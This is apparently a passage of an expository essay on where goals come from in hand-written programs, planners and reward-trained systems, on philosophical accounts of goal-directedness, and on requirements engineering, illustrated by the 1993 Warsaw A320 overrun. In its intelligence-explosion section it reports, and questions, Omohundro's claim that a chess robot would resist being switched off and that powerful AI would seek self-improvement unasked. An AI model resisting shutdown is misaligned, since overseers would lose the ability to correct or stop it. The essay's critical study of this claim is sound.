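# Goals in conventional software and in learning systems, and what arguments for an intelligence explosion assume

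## Programs, training and the question of where goals come from

In computing, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends towards. With conventional software, people decide what a program has to achieve, and programmers write instructions to achieve it. In machine learning, a computer adjusts a system's behaviour automatically, using data or a score, and the trained system can pursue intermediate goals that nobody wrote down. The origin of goals also matters to a long-running debate about artificial intelligence (AI), over whether machines that design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence.

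People in that debate often use the language of desire, saying for example that a chess program "wants" to win. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) goes much further in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. He claims that a chess-playing robot would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, and he says of powerful AI systems in general that "they are going to want to self-improve". Textbooks also use this language. *Agent Design Space*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains a simple goal as a proposition that the agent "wants to be true in a final state".

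These statements are puzzling if taken literally. A program is a list of instructions that a processor carries out one by one. The instructions of a chess program compare positions and pick moves, and none of them is a wish. In Communications of the ACM, Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, asks how a future machine that "wanted" to improve itself would have acquired that want.

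Perhaps a computer could not acquire a goal that nobody programmed into it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) recalls a cliché of early computing symposia, that a computer does only what it is programmed to do unless it breaks down. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge opens *Intelligent Agents* with a stricter version, that a programmer must anticipate, plan and code every action a computer performs.

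Good already thought the cliché was becoming less convincing, because programs could by then play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. His example is the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof takes a triangle AOB, where OA = OB, and compares it with the same triangle read in reverse, BOA. Side OA matches OB, side OB matches OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the triangles are congruent and the base angles are equal. A program that finds this proof follows its instructions throughout, but nobody put the proof into them. Wooldridge's sentence is therefore true of the instructions but too strong as a claim about what they produce.

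### One delivery robot, built three ways

Suppose an office needs a robot to carry coffee and mail to a man named Sam. Engineers can build it with hand-written rules, with a planner that accepts a goal, or with a policy that they train by reward. (A policy is whatever rule, hand-written or learned, picks the robot's action in each situation.)

The rule-following robot appears in the same textbook, in *Hierarchical Control*. It rolls forward at constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight. A single whisker, pointing 30 degrees to the right of its heading, detects contact with an obstacle. The part of the program that steers amounts to this:

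```
while the robot has not arrived and steps remain:
    if the whisker touches something, steer left
    otherwise, if the target is straight ahead, go straight
    otherwise, if the target is to the left, steer left
    otherwise, steer right
```

A second short program sits above this one. It holds a list of places, looks up the coordinates of the next place, passes them down, and moves on when the robot arrives or after 200 steps. In the textbook's simulation, the robot completes a round of four stops and gets past two obstacles, although it has no map and no advance information about the obstacles. To have the robot bring Sam coffee, a programmer would put the coffee shop and then Sam's office on the list. The goal comes from the programmer, who writes it as a list of destinations and a few steering rules that don't mention coffee.

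The textbook's chapter *Planning with Certainty* reduces the planning robot's building to four locations: coffee shop, office, mail room and laboratory. Five facts describe any situation: where the robot is, whether it has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether the robot has the mail. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible states. For each of the robot's six actions, a programmer writes a precondition, which must hold before the robot can act, and an effect. The robot can pick up coffee only if it is at the coffee shop without coffee, and the effect is that it has coffee. It can deliver coffee only if it is at the office with coffee, and afterwards it has none and Sam no longer wants any.

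The program finds its own route by searching from the present state through the states that its actions lead to, until it reaches one that meets the goal condition. If the robot starts at the coffee shop with empty hands and the condition is that Sam no longer wants coffee, the search returns a plan to pick up coffee, move to the office and deliver the coffee. As *Forward Planning*, from the same chapter, notes, the space of states to search is the same whatever the goal, so an operator can replace the condition with one about Sam's mail and leave the rest of the program alone. The operator supplies the goal as data, in the form of a condition on the state of the world.

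The distinction between written and unwritten goals is already unclear in the planning robot. Nobody told it to get coffee, but its search added that step because the robot must have coffee before it can deliver it. Still, anyone can print the plan, read the step and trace it to an action description that a programmer typed.

For the trained robot, the engineers wrote a reward function instead of a list of stops or a goal condition. A reward function is a formula that gives a number after each action, such as +1 when coffee reaches Sam and 0 otherwise. A training program then adjusted the robot's policy over many attempts to increase these numbers. The engineers put the reward into the training process, and whatever goal the robot has afterwards lies in numerical settings that the process arrived at by itself.

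### What training changes

The trained robot's policy is usually a neural network, a large formula that turns input numbers (camera pixels, sensor readings) into output numbers (a score for each possible action). It does this by repeated multiplication and addition, with some simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training changes the weights but normally not the structure of the formula.

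A network with a single weight illustrates how training works. Its one input measures how stripy a picture is, and it should output 1 for a zebra. The weight starts at 0.1, so for a zebra picture with stripiness 2 the network outputs 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is 0.8 too low. The training program multiplies this error by the input and by a small step size, here 0.1, and adds the result to the weight, which becomes 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.26. The network now outputs 0.52 for the same picture, and about 0.71 after one more round. Large networks have billions of weights and train on enormous numbers of examples, but each adjustment is still a small numerical change in the direction that improves a score. Hill has this in mind when she denies that a neural network "wants" to learn what a zebra looks like, since the code adds to or subtracts from the weights after a numerical comparison.

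She is right about the code, but the word "program" tends to cover both the training program and the weights it produces. The training program is conventional software that does what its programmers wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. Explaining why the finished robot turns left at the mail room requires examining the weights, because reading the training program will not explain it. Good saw something of this in 1962, when he suggested in a note to his essay that people would tend to credit a machine with a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such judgements to arise from reinforcement.

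Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains by reward. A zebra picture comes with a right answer. A robot's left turn does not, and all the training program has to go on is how much reward followed. The textbook's *Reinforcement Learning Problem* describes the cycle: the agent (the system that acts) observes the state of the world and the reward it has just received, then takes an action, and the cycle repeats. At the start it has no information about what its actions do or what earns reward. What counts is the total over time, which engineers call the return,

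G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the sixth step contributes 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The training program strengthens tendencies to act in ways that led to a high return and weakens the others.

Engineers still have to choose the reward, which involves a trade-off. According to a University of Washington lecture, a reward of +1 only at the goal describes the task accurately but is slow to learn from. A dense reward, which rises as the robot nears the goal, gives the training program more information to learn from, but it also rewards the robot for getting close without bringing Sam the drink.

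*Reinforcement Learning Problem* uses a small game to show what training can produce. An agent moves about a grid of 25 squares. Prizes worth 10 appear in the corners from time to time, and monsters appear on certain squares. An agent caught by a monster is damaged, and if it was already damaged, it loses points. One square holds a repair station. The agent is not told any of this. Its input is one of 250 states (25 squares, damaged or not, and five possibilities for the prize), and it has four actions and receives a reward after each. Going to the repair station earns nothing in itself, and for a long time in training it looks useless. But to score well, the agent must learn to go there when damaged, even though nobody wrote "get repaired" into the reward function. The agent also has no action description that mentions repair, as a planner would.

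Engineers accept such an opaque method because, as *Agent Design Space* observes, they often have no good model of the robot and its surroundings from which to write rules. Even for the tiny monster game, according to the textbook, it is surprisingly difficult to write a good controller by hand.

The same textbook states that the goal of a reinforcement learning agent is to maximise its discounted reward. That is a fair description of the problem the engineers pose, but it does not settle what the trained policy is directed at after training. That could be reward, coffee in Sam's office, or something that happened to correlate with both during training.

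Language-model agents, which now do much of the work people associate with AI agents, combine all these elements. A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast body of text. Developers then usually train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. By itself, the model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, programmers wrap it in a loop of conventional code. The code gives the model a task in words, carries out any commands in its output, such as running a program or searching for a page, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, until the output marks the task as finished.

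The programmer of a language-model agent writes a loop, the user supplies a goal, and training has set the policy. The agent uses this goal differently from how the planning robot uses its condition. The planner tests each state against the condition, whereas the language model receives the user's sentence as input, and what it does next depends on weights learned in training rather than written by a programmer.

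### From "could" to "would"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The reasoning starts from what the machine *could* do, but the paper's abstract states what will happen: "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". Something has to account for the step from ability to action, since a locksmith who could open every door in the street won't do so without a reason.

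In his 1962 essay, Good proposed that people would educate a machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The goal comes from outside, much as the planning robot's does. Good saw that the machine's own motives might interfere, since a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

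Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. He says it doesn't matter what the goal is or whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. An improved version of the system would be better at accomplishing the goal from then on, so in his view nearly any goal gives the system a motive to improve itself, even if nobody asks it to.

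The delivery robots suggest that how a system is built matters more than this argument allows. The rule-following robot steers left when its whisker touches something, and a faster computer would not make it try to redesign itself. The planning robot has six actions, none of which changes the robot itself. If its search ran a million times faster, it would find the route to Sam's office sooner, but its plans would never include self-improvement unless someone added that action and its effects to the robot's description of the world. Omohundro can fairly reply that he means far more powerful systems, which can change their own software and model what the change would do. That reply fits the trained robot and the language-model agent better, though nobody can settle the matter for those systems by reading their code.

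An intelligence explosion does not strictly require a machine with goals of its own. Engineers could drive the process by asking each generation of machines to design the next, and they could also stop asking. The argument depends on the machine's own goals if it assumes that the process would continue when nobody asks for it, or when people ask the machine to stop.

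## What it means for a system to be directed at a goal

Whether a machine could have goals of its own depends on what counts as having a goal. Philosophers and scientists have argued about this since the 1940s, mostly with animals and simple machines in mind. They usually start from behaviour that tends towards one outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances, but disagree about what else a system needs to have a goal. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues still find the concept "philosophically problematic" in *Mistakes in action* (2025).

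Some definitions of goal-directedness are based on error correction, some on a pattern in behaviour, some on whether it is useful to describe the system as having a goal, and some on a state inside the system or a history of learning. A marble in a bowl, a thermostat, a homing missile, a faulty printer and a chess program illustrate the differences.

### Correcting an error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study animals and machines in the same way, by relating an object's outputs to its inputs and ignoring its internal structure. (Teleology is explanation by purposes.) They defined behaviour broadly, as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that by this definition even a still object "behaves" if other things move around it.

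Behaviour is purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy and an observer can interpret what it does as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A roulette wheel does not qualify, because its makers design it to have no purpose. A clock is made for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun does not qualify either, because someone can fire it at random as well as use it for a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies because pursuing the target is part of how it works.

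The torpedo relies on negative feedback, which means that it responds to the margin of error, the gap between its present state and the goal, by reducing it. Suppose its heading is 8 degrees off target and each correction subtracts k times the current error, leaving (1 − k) times that error. With k = 0.5, the error falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. With k = 2.5, every correction overshoots, and the error swings from 8 to −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of failure in a machine that chases a moving light. They compared it to the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths, until the water spills.

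That comparison counts in favor of the account, since one mechanism covers both a hand and a machine without reference to wishes. The account also fits the thermostat. When the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the thermostat responds to the 3-degree gap by running the heating until the gap is gone.

But Rosenblueth and colleagues also held that "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time", and a goal that does not exist sends no signals. A heat-seeking missile launched into an empty sky has no target and therefore no margin of error, yet it would turn towards an aircraft if one appeared, and it seems natural to describe it as searching for one. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) gives the biological example of a salmon returning to a home stream that has dried up, and he takes such cases to undermine any definition by feedback alone.

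The objection is weaker against the thermostat. Its goal is a temperature, and it measures its error against the setting on its own dial, whether or not the room has ever been that warm. A defender could say something similar about the missile, whose circuits may store a description of the heat pattern it tracks. That seems right to me as engineering, but it places the goal inside the machine, and Rosenblueth and colleagues had decided to ignore what was inside.

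### One end, many routes

Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel, wanted a definition of goal-directed behaviour that would cover people, organisms without intentions, and machines. Under Nagel's definition, such behaviour is plastic and persistent. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to events that would otherwise keep it from that state.

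Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. If the animal drinks or sweats, the two rates change until the water content returns to near 90%. This requires no intention and no signal from an outside target. Nagel thought the definition also suited a tadpole's development into a frog, which bears little resemblance to acting on a desire.

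A marble in a bowl passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after being flicked. Nagel accepted that if such things counted, "well nigh all processes" would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous. The 1943 account excludes the marble because it supplies no energy of its own, but a steel pendulum bob above a battery-powered electromagnet would meet that requirement.

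Nagel's remedy was to require that the quantities governing a goal-directed system can vary independently. In the bowl, physics ties the marble's displacement directly to the force that pulls it back. Bedau tries several readings of this requirement, and each one lets in something silly or shuts out something genuine:

- If the system needs two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length.
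- If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum over a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back.
- If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the kidneys and muscles drop out, because each responds separately to the blood.
- If the disturbing and restoring forces must be independent of each other, most genuine cases drop out, because a working system balances the two.

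Nagel then proposed that the balance must come from the way the system is put together. His example was the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that regulates a steam engine's speed. Once an engineer unhitches it from the engine, any speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl also stops returning to the bottom if someone smashes the bowl, so Nagel's condition doesn't exclude the marble. Requiring a complicated causal path doesn't help either, because a pendulum would still be just a pendulum if, as Bedau imagines, its length depended on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

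McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, keeps persistence and plasticity as criteria and looks for the organisation that produces them. He argues that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes and even evolution all involve an entity that moves within a larger structure. The direction can come from the surroundings, as when a bacterium follows a trail of food. But a marble in a bowl also moves within a larger structure, so containment alone is not enough to make a system goal-directed.

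Bedau suggests that the marble is not goal-directed because its behaviour does no good to anything. If a creature used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but it would now be part of a goal-directed system. This view is awkward for software, because if training left a program steadily and skilfully pursuing something of no use to anybody, including the program, Bedau would have to deny that it had a goal.

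### Treating a system as an agent

All these repairs assume that people already know which things are goal-directed, and Okasha doubts this. The explanations of how a salamander regrows a limb and how a salmon finds its stream have little in common. Psychologists have found that people see purposes everywhere from a young age. Okasha suggests that these processes may belong together only because they provoke the same reaction in human observers.

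Taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent. An observer credits the system with desires and with beliefs that suit its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), which builds a formal measure on this idea, summarises Dennett as roughly holding that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, and that people can only ask how well that description models it.

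A chess program is the ideal case for predicting behavior from a goal. A spectator who assumes that the program is trying to win, and that it takes account of the whole board, can predict that it will capture an undefended queen. Making the same prediction from the program's instructions could mean tracing billions of them. For the marble, "it wants to reach the bottom" adds nothing to a prediction based on gravity. For the thermostat, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" does predict what it will do, but hardly better than the rule that the heating comes on below 20.

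Robin Hill writes in Communications of the ACM that when a printer produces blank page after blank page, nobody raises the alarm that its software is driven to consume all available resources. Dennett's intentional stance helps to explain why. If a printer wanted to produce blank pages, we might expect it to do something about an empty paper tray, but a real printer just stops. Hill is also unwilling to say that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, "wants" to win. Dennett would disagree, since treating AlphaGo as a player who wants to win predicts a great deal about how it plays.

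An obvious objection is that goals should not depend on who is looking. Bedau raises this against the idea that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state, which would imply that there were no goals before humans and that undiscovered organisms have none. Dennett's position handles the objection better, because a description can fit an undiscovered animal's behaviour even if nobody ever uses it. But how much the description helps does depend on the observer. A spectator gains a lot by treating the chess program as an agent, while a being that could trace every instruction instantly would gain nothing. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

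### Acting as if, and representing

A description can also predict behaviour well but be wrong about the mechanism. Okasha's example is *Portia*, a hunting spider that makes long detours to reach its prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, which happens to produce a direct route, although it seems to survey the terrain and plan. The rule-following delivery robot gets round obstacles in much the same way.

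Okasha thinks a more promising candidate for a real goal is an inner state that represents the outcome and helps cause the behaviour. The system compares the represented outcome with how things are and acts to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious. This account also covers cases where the target is missing, since a salmon can represent a stream that no longer exists.

Nagel had objected to an earlier proposal of this kind, from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who located the goal in an evolved genetic program. Nobody can see such a program, Nagel argued, so people must be judging goals by something else. Okasha rejects the argument because it confuses how people recognise a goal with what it is to have one. (He rejects Mayr's program too, but because genes depend so heavily on their surroundings that "program" is at best a metaphor.)

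Experiments can still give evidence about a system's internal workings. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson asks whether an animal's action depends on whether it currently values the result. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson classes the action as a habit. For an action to count as goal-directed, he also requires that the rat can learn when a different action starts producing the food, a requirement Okasha considers too demanding.

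The delivery robots would also behave differently if Sam stopped wanting coffee. The planning robot would have nothing left to do, because the world would already meet its goal condition, but the rule-following robot would still go to the coffee shop.

It remains difficult to say what makes an inner state represent anything. Ruth Millikan and other philosophers look to its history of selection or learning, which supplies a standard of success or error. Fred Dretske built a theory of action along these lines, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out its three conditions:

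1. An internal state of the system goes along with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes along with that feature.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three of Dretske's conditions. Its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view, pecking then brings food, and learning connects the state to the pecking. The state now represents red pellets, which are in front of the bird. The conditions do not require a state that represents the outcome, such as a full stomach.

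Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or design could set it up just as well. The simple reply is that thermostats would then be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin calls this reply unsatisfying but grants Dretske the learning requirement for the sake of argument, so the case for excluding thermostats is weaker than it may appear from the table of verdicts below.

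His own objection is that Dretske's account counts too many systems as goal-directed. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets the three conditions. Training gives it an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and connects that pattern to the output "panda". Yet AlexNet does not seem to pursue anything, and its answer has no effect on which picture comes next.

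Butlin therefore adds that the system must learn from the way its outputs change its later inputs, and that this learning must favour outputs that contribute to success over a whole episode. Reinforcement learning meets both conditions, as the repair station in the monster game illustrates. On his view, a system trained this way still has goals after its engineers stop the training, because its training history still explains what it does.

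In Butlin's most telling case, engineers train one system by reinforcement learning, record what it does in each situation, and train a second system to copy the record. Butlin counts only the first as an agent, because only its training responded to the consequences of its actions. This distinction is consistent, but it is of little use to someone who has to predict or control the two systems as long as they behave alike.

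Butlin deliberately leaves representation out of his account of agency. The planning robot represents its goal explicitly, but it is not an agent on his account because it has learned nothing. Monte Carlo control is a learning method that records how much reward follows each action in each situation, averages the results and favours the actions with the best averages. Butlin counts a system that learns in this way as an agent, although it need not represent which states its actions lead to.

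### Five cases and programs in general

The table has separate columns for inner representation and history of learning because a system can have one without the other. The verdict on the torpedo comes from Rosenblueth and colleagues, the one on the marble from Nagel and Bedau, and the one on the thermostat from Butlin. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions to new cases, and some are debatable.

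| Case | Feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Interpretation | Inner representation | Learning from consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Barely | Arguably, its dial setting | No |
| Homing missile | Yes, if there is a target | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it stores a description of the target | Only after training by reward |
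| Printer with blank pages | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it tests for checkmate | Only after training by reward |

The printer fails every test. It keeps printing pages, but persistence in Nagel's sense requires making up for interference. Printing software that resends a job after a paper jam does show some persistence, but it is directed at finishing the job, and the software would do the same if the pages were full of text. The chess program passes the feedback test only loosely, because it responds to the position on the board but has no simple measure of its distance from checkmate.

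On the feedback account, a program is directed at a goal if it senses the results of its actions and corrects them. A program that switches on extra computers when a website gets busy qualifies, but a payroll program that runs through a list once and stops does not. Nagel's two marks, persistence and plasticity, cover many more programs. For example, one simple sorting program goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until none are left to swap. It shows plasticity because it reaches the sorted list from any starting order, and persistence because its later passes correct any entries that are scrambled partway through. It is therefore hard to exclude on Nagel's marks, though few people would say it has a goal in any interesting sense.

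On the interpretive account, it can be worthwhile for a program's users to treat it as an agent, but not for the programmer who knows how it works. An account based on inner representation requires examining the program's internal workings. The planning robot represents its goal in the condition about Sam's coffee. A chess program that tests positions for checkmate represents checkmate in a similar way, but it need not contain anything that represents being switched off. So even if it has the goal of winning, it would not necessarily resist an operator who tried to switch it off, in the way Omohundro claimed his chess robot would.

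Butlin's account excludes every hand-written program, however capable, and includes many systems trained by reward. It also excludes language models that have only learned to predict the next word, because their outputs during that training do not affect what they receive next. That reason does not apply to models trained by reward on long tasks, where each command a model issues changes what it reads afterwards.

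## How conventional software pursues a specified requirement

A payroll program multiplies hours by rates, subtracts tax and writes a file of payment instructions. The company bought it so that staff would have their wages by Friday, but that goal appears nowhere in its code. The wages arrive because a bank acts on the file. Much conventional software works this way. People hold the goal and work out in advance how the program must behave to achieve it. Planners, like the one in the second delivery robot, store a goal as data and derive the intermediate steps from it. They are harder to reconcile with the view that only learning systems form intermediate goals.

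### From a wish about the world to a specification

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that deals with what a system has to achieve. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed an influential account of it in a series of papers in the 1990s. They use "environment" to mean the part of the world that the machine will interact with, where people will see and judge its effects. In her summary of one of the papers, Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

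Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, keeps three descriptions apart:

- The requirement, R, is a condition in the environment that the customer wants the machine to bring about. For a lift, it might be that the car comes to a floor when somebody presses the button there.
- The domain assumptions, W, describe what holds in the environment whatever the machine does. For example, the lift car can only move up and down its shaft.
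- The specification, S, describes how the machine must behave at its boundary with the environment. It can mention only events and states that the two share, such as a sensor coming on or a motor starting.

If the engineers have done their work properly, then

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from W and S, without any further facts about the environment. (Jackson writes E, for environment, where other versions of the scheme have W, for world.)

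The lift shows why the assumptions are needed. Its computer has no direct access to the car's position. It can only set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson uses facts about the equipment to connect these to the car's movement. The car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting in the upward direction. The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it. When the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

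The specification for an upward trip is to set the direction to up, start the motor, wait for the sensor at the requested floor, and stop the motor. The car rises until it is 8.25 inches below the floor, where the sensor comes on. The computer stops the motor, and the car coasts 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which satisfies the requirement.

Suppose that after years of wear the car coasts 10 inches instead of 8. It now stops 1.75 inches above the floor, and passengers trip on the way out. The program still satisfies S. The error is in W, and testing the program alone could not reveal it.

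Jackson holds that a specification must reduce to statements of the form "whenever c is true, cause e within time t" or "whenever c is true, do not permit e". The condition c can depend only on the history of the shared events and states, and e is something the machine controls. A programmer can implement such statements without knowing what a lift is for, which is why the purpose is hard to find in the finished code.

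Some requirements have no specification. A customer might ask for the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. The requirement is easy to state, but ordinary buttons and sensors can't tell one passenger from another, so no program could satisfy it. Jackson argues that somebody has to change the environment first.

With enough effort, engineers can prove mathematically that a program satisfies its specification. The robotics researcher Chris Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, warns that such methods cover "how to define a system, not what system to define". The proof takes the specification as given, so it can't show that the specified behaviour is the right one.

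### Splitting a goal until one agent can satisfy each part

Jackson's lift needs only a handful of facts, but larger systems need many more, and people and devices do part of the work. Analysts can divide up that work using KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde helped to develop. In KAOS, a goal is a statement of what should hold in the world, and an agent is a person, device or program that can take responsibility for a goal. Analysts split a goal into subgoals and keep splitting until each subgoal can be satisfied by a single agent. They use facts about the domain to prove that the subgoals together guarantee the goal above them. An agent can take on a goal only if it can observe what the goal depends on and control what the goal requires it to change.

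van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, uses the example of an automatic handbrake, which should release when the driver wants to set off and stay on otherwise. The controller can't take on that goal directly, because it has no way to sense what the driver wants. It can, however, read a variable called motor.Regime, which stands for engine speed, and set another called handBrakeCtrl. A KAOS-style refinement of the example might look like this:

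| Subgoal or assumption | Responsible |
|---|---|
| The driver presses the accelerator when, and only when, he or she wants to set off | Driver |
| Engine speed rises when, and only when, the driver presses the accelerator | Engine |
| motor.Regime reads "up" when, and only when, engine speed has risen | Sensor |
| handBrakeCtrl is "off" when, and only when, motor.Regime reads "up" | Controller program |
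| The handbrake releases when, and only when, handBrakeCtrl is "off" | Brake mechanism |

If all five statements hold, the brake releases at the right moments. But the program contains only the fourth, as a single conditional instruction that doesn't mention a driver or an intention to go anywhere. The intermediate goals are on the analysts' diagram and affect the program only through the instruction the analysts derived from them. A reader with the code but not the diagram would have to guess why the brake depends on engine speed.

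The first row is what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, something people ought to do but the machine cannot enforce. The second row is false because, as he notes, engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. If that happened while the car was waiting on a slope, the controller would release the brake. An engineer who studied only the brakes would probably miss this, and van Lamsweerde argues that the analysis has to cover the air conditioning even though it seems unrelated to handbrakes. One possible repair is to have the controller read the accelerator pedal directly.

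### The Lufthansa accident at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

The A320 has three ways of slowing down on the ground. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels. Thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. The third is ordinary wheel brakes. Spoilers or reversers that came out fully in flight could cause a crash, so the requirement has two sides: they must work once the aircraft has landed, and they must not work before. The aircraft's computers cannot sense landing as such. They have sensors for the wheels and for the struts, which are the shock absorbers of the landing gear. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation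 Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives these conditions:

| Device, once the crew has selected it | Condition for it to operate |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Both main struts are under compression, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or the wheels on both main landing gears turn faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Both main struts are under compression |
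| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | The wheels on both main landing gears turn faster than 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

(The report's narrative of the flight ties the wheel brakes to 72 knots as well, but its technical description explicitly rules that out.)

In this scheme, the table is a simplified S. The matching W is the assumption that an aircraft's weight compresses both main struts once it has landed, but not while it is in the air. The assumption looks safe because compressing the two struts takes a combined load of 12,600 kg, about a fifth of what this aircraft weighed.

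The condition was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. The crew had been warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and approached about 20 knots faster than normal to allow for it. A weather front was crossing the airport, and by touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind component of 18 knots, above its limit of 10. The pilot banked to the right against the crosswind, and the right landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The airspeed was about 152 knots, compared with a normal speed of about 130 for that weight, and the wings were still carrying much of the load. The flight recorder didn't register the left landing gear on the ground until the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway, when its airspeed was down to 136 knots.

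The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact and, when nothing happened, called for help from the other pilot. Four seconds after that contact, the crew set the reverser levers to full. The brakes and reversers did not respond because a condition in the software was not yet true, though from the cockpit it may have seemed that the aircraft was resisting its pilots. When the left strut finally compressed, the spoilers were fully up within two seconds, the wheel brakes began to work after about four, and the reversers reached full operation in five. By then, too little of the remaining 1,275 metres was left for the aircraft to stop. It crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit the embankment 90 metres beyond it.

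The Main Commission estimated that, at the average braking it achieved, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway. It had covered 755 metres between the two contacts, and a rough calculation suggests that this delay mattered. Stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At first contact the aircraft's ground speed was 87.5 metres per second, and it later slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate it would have stopped about 1,820 metres from first contact, and 2,030 metres were available. But braking might well have been less effective at that higher speed on a flooded runway, so the 200-metre margin is far from certain.

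The commission named the crew's incorrect decisions and actions, not the software, as the cause, and found that the crew could still have abandoned the landing. It added that the aircraft's design features also affected what the crew did, as did a manual that gave too little information about landing distances at higher speeds. The W, S ⊢ R scheme explains why the braking started late, which is a narrower question than why the aircraft crashed.

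A defender of the design could also argue that an aircraft with one side barely touching the runway and its wings still lifting has not really landed. On that view, the domain assumption was true and the fault was in the requirement, which referred to landing when the crew needed to slow down as soon as any wheels were rolling. Jackson recognises both kinds of mistake, the imprecise requirement and the false belief about the environment. As a remedy, he proposes writing down, for every basic term in a requirement, a rule for recognising what it refers to in the world. He illustrates the danger with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve was open but the indicator meant to show its position actually reflected the current in the electromagnet that worked it. A careful definition of "landed" might similarly have exposed the gap in the A320's logic.

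Either way, the software behaved as its specification required. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers came on when their conditions were met. The commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency way for crews to use both devices regardless of those conditions. This would change S and somewhat reduce the protection in flight, and people have to decide whether that is acceptable. The braking logic had no goal of stopping before the end of the runway, so nothing in it could have led it to try another way of stopping.

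### Programs that derive their own subgoals

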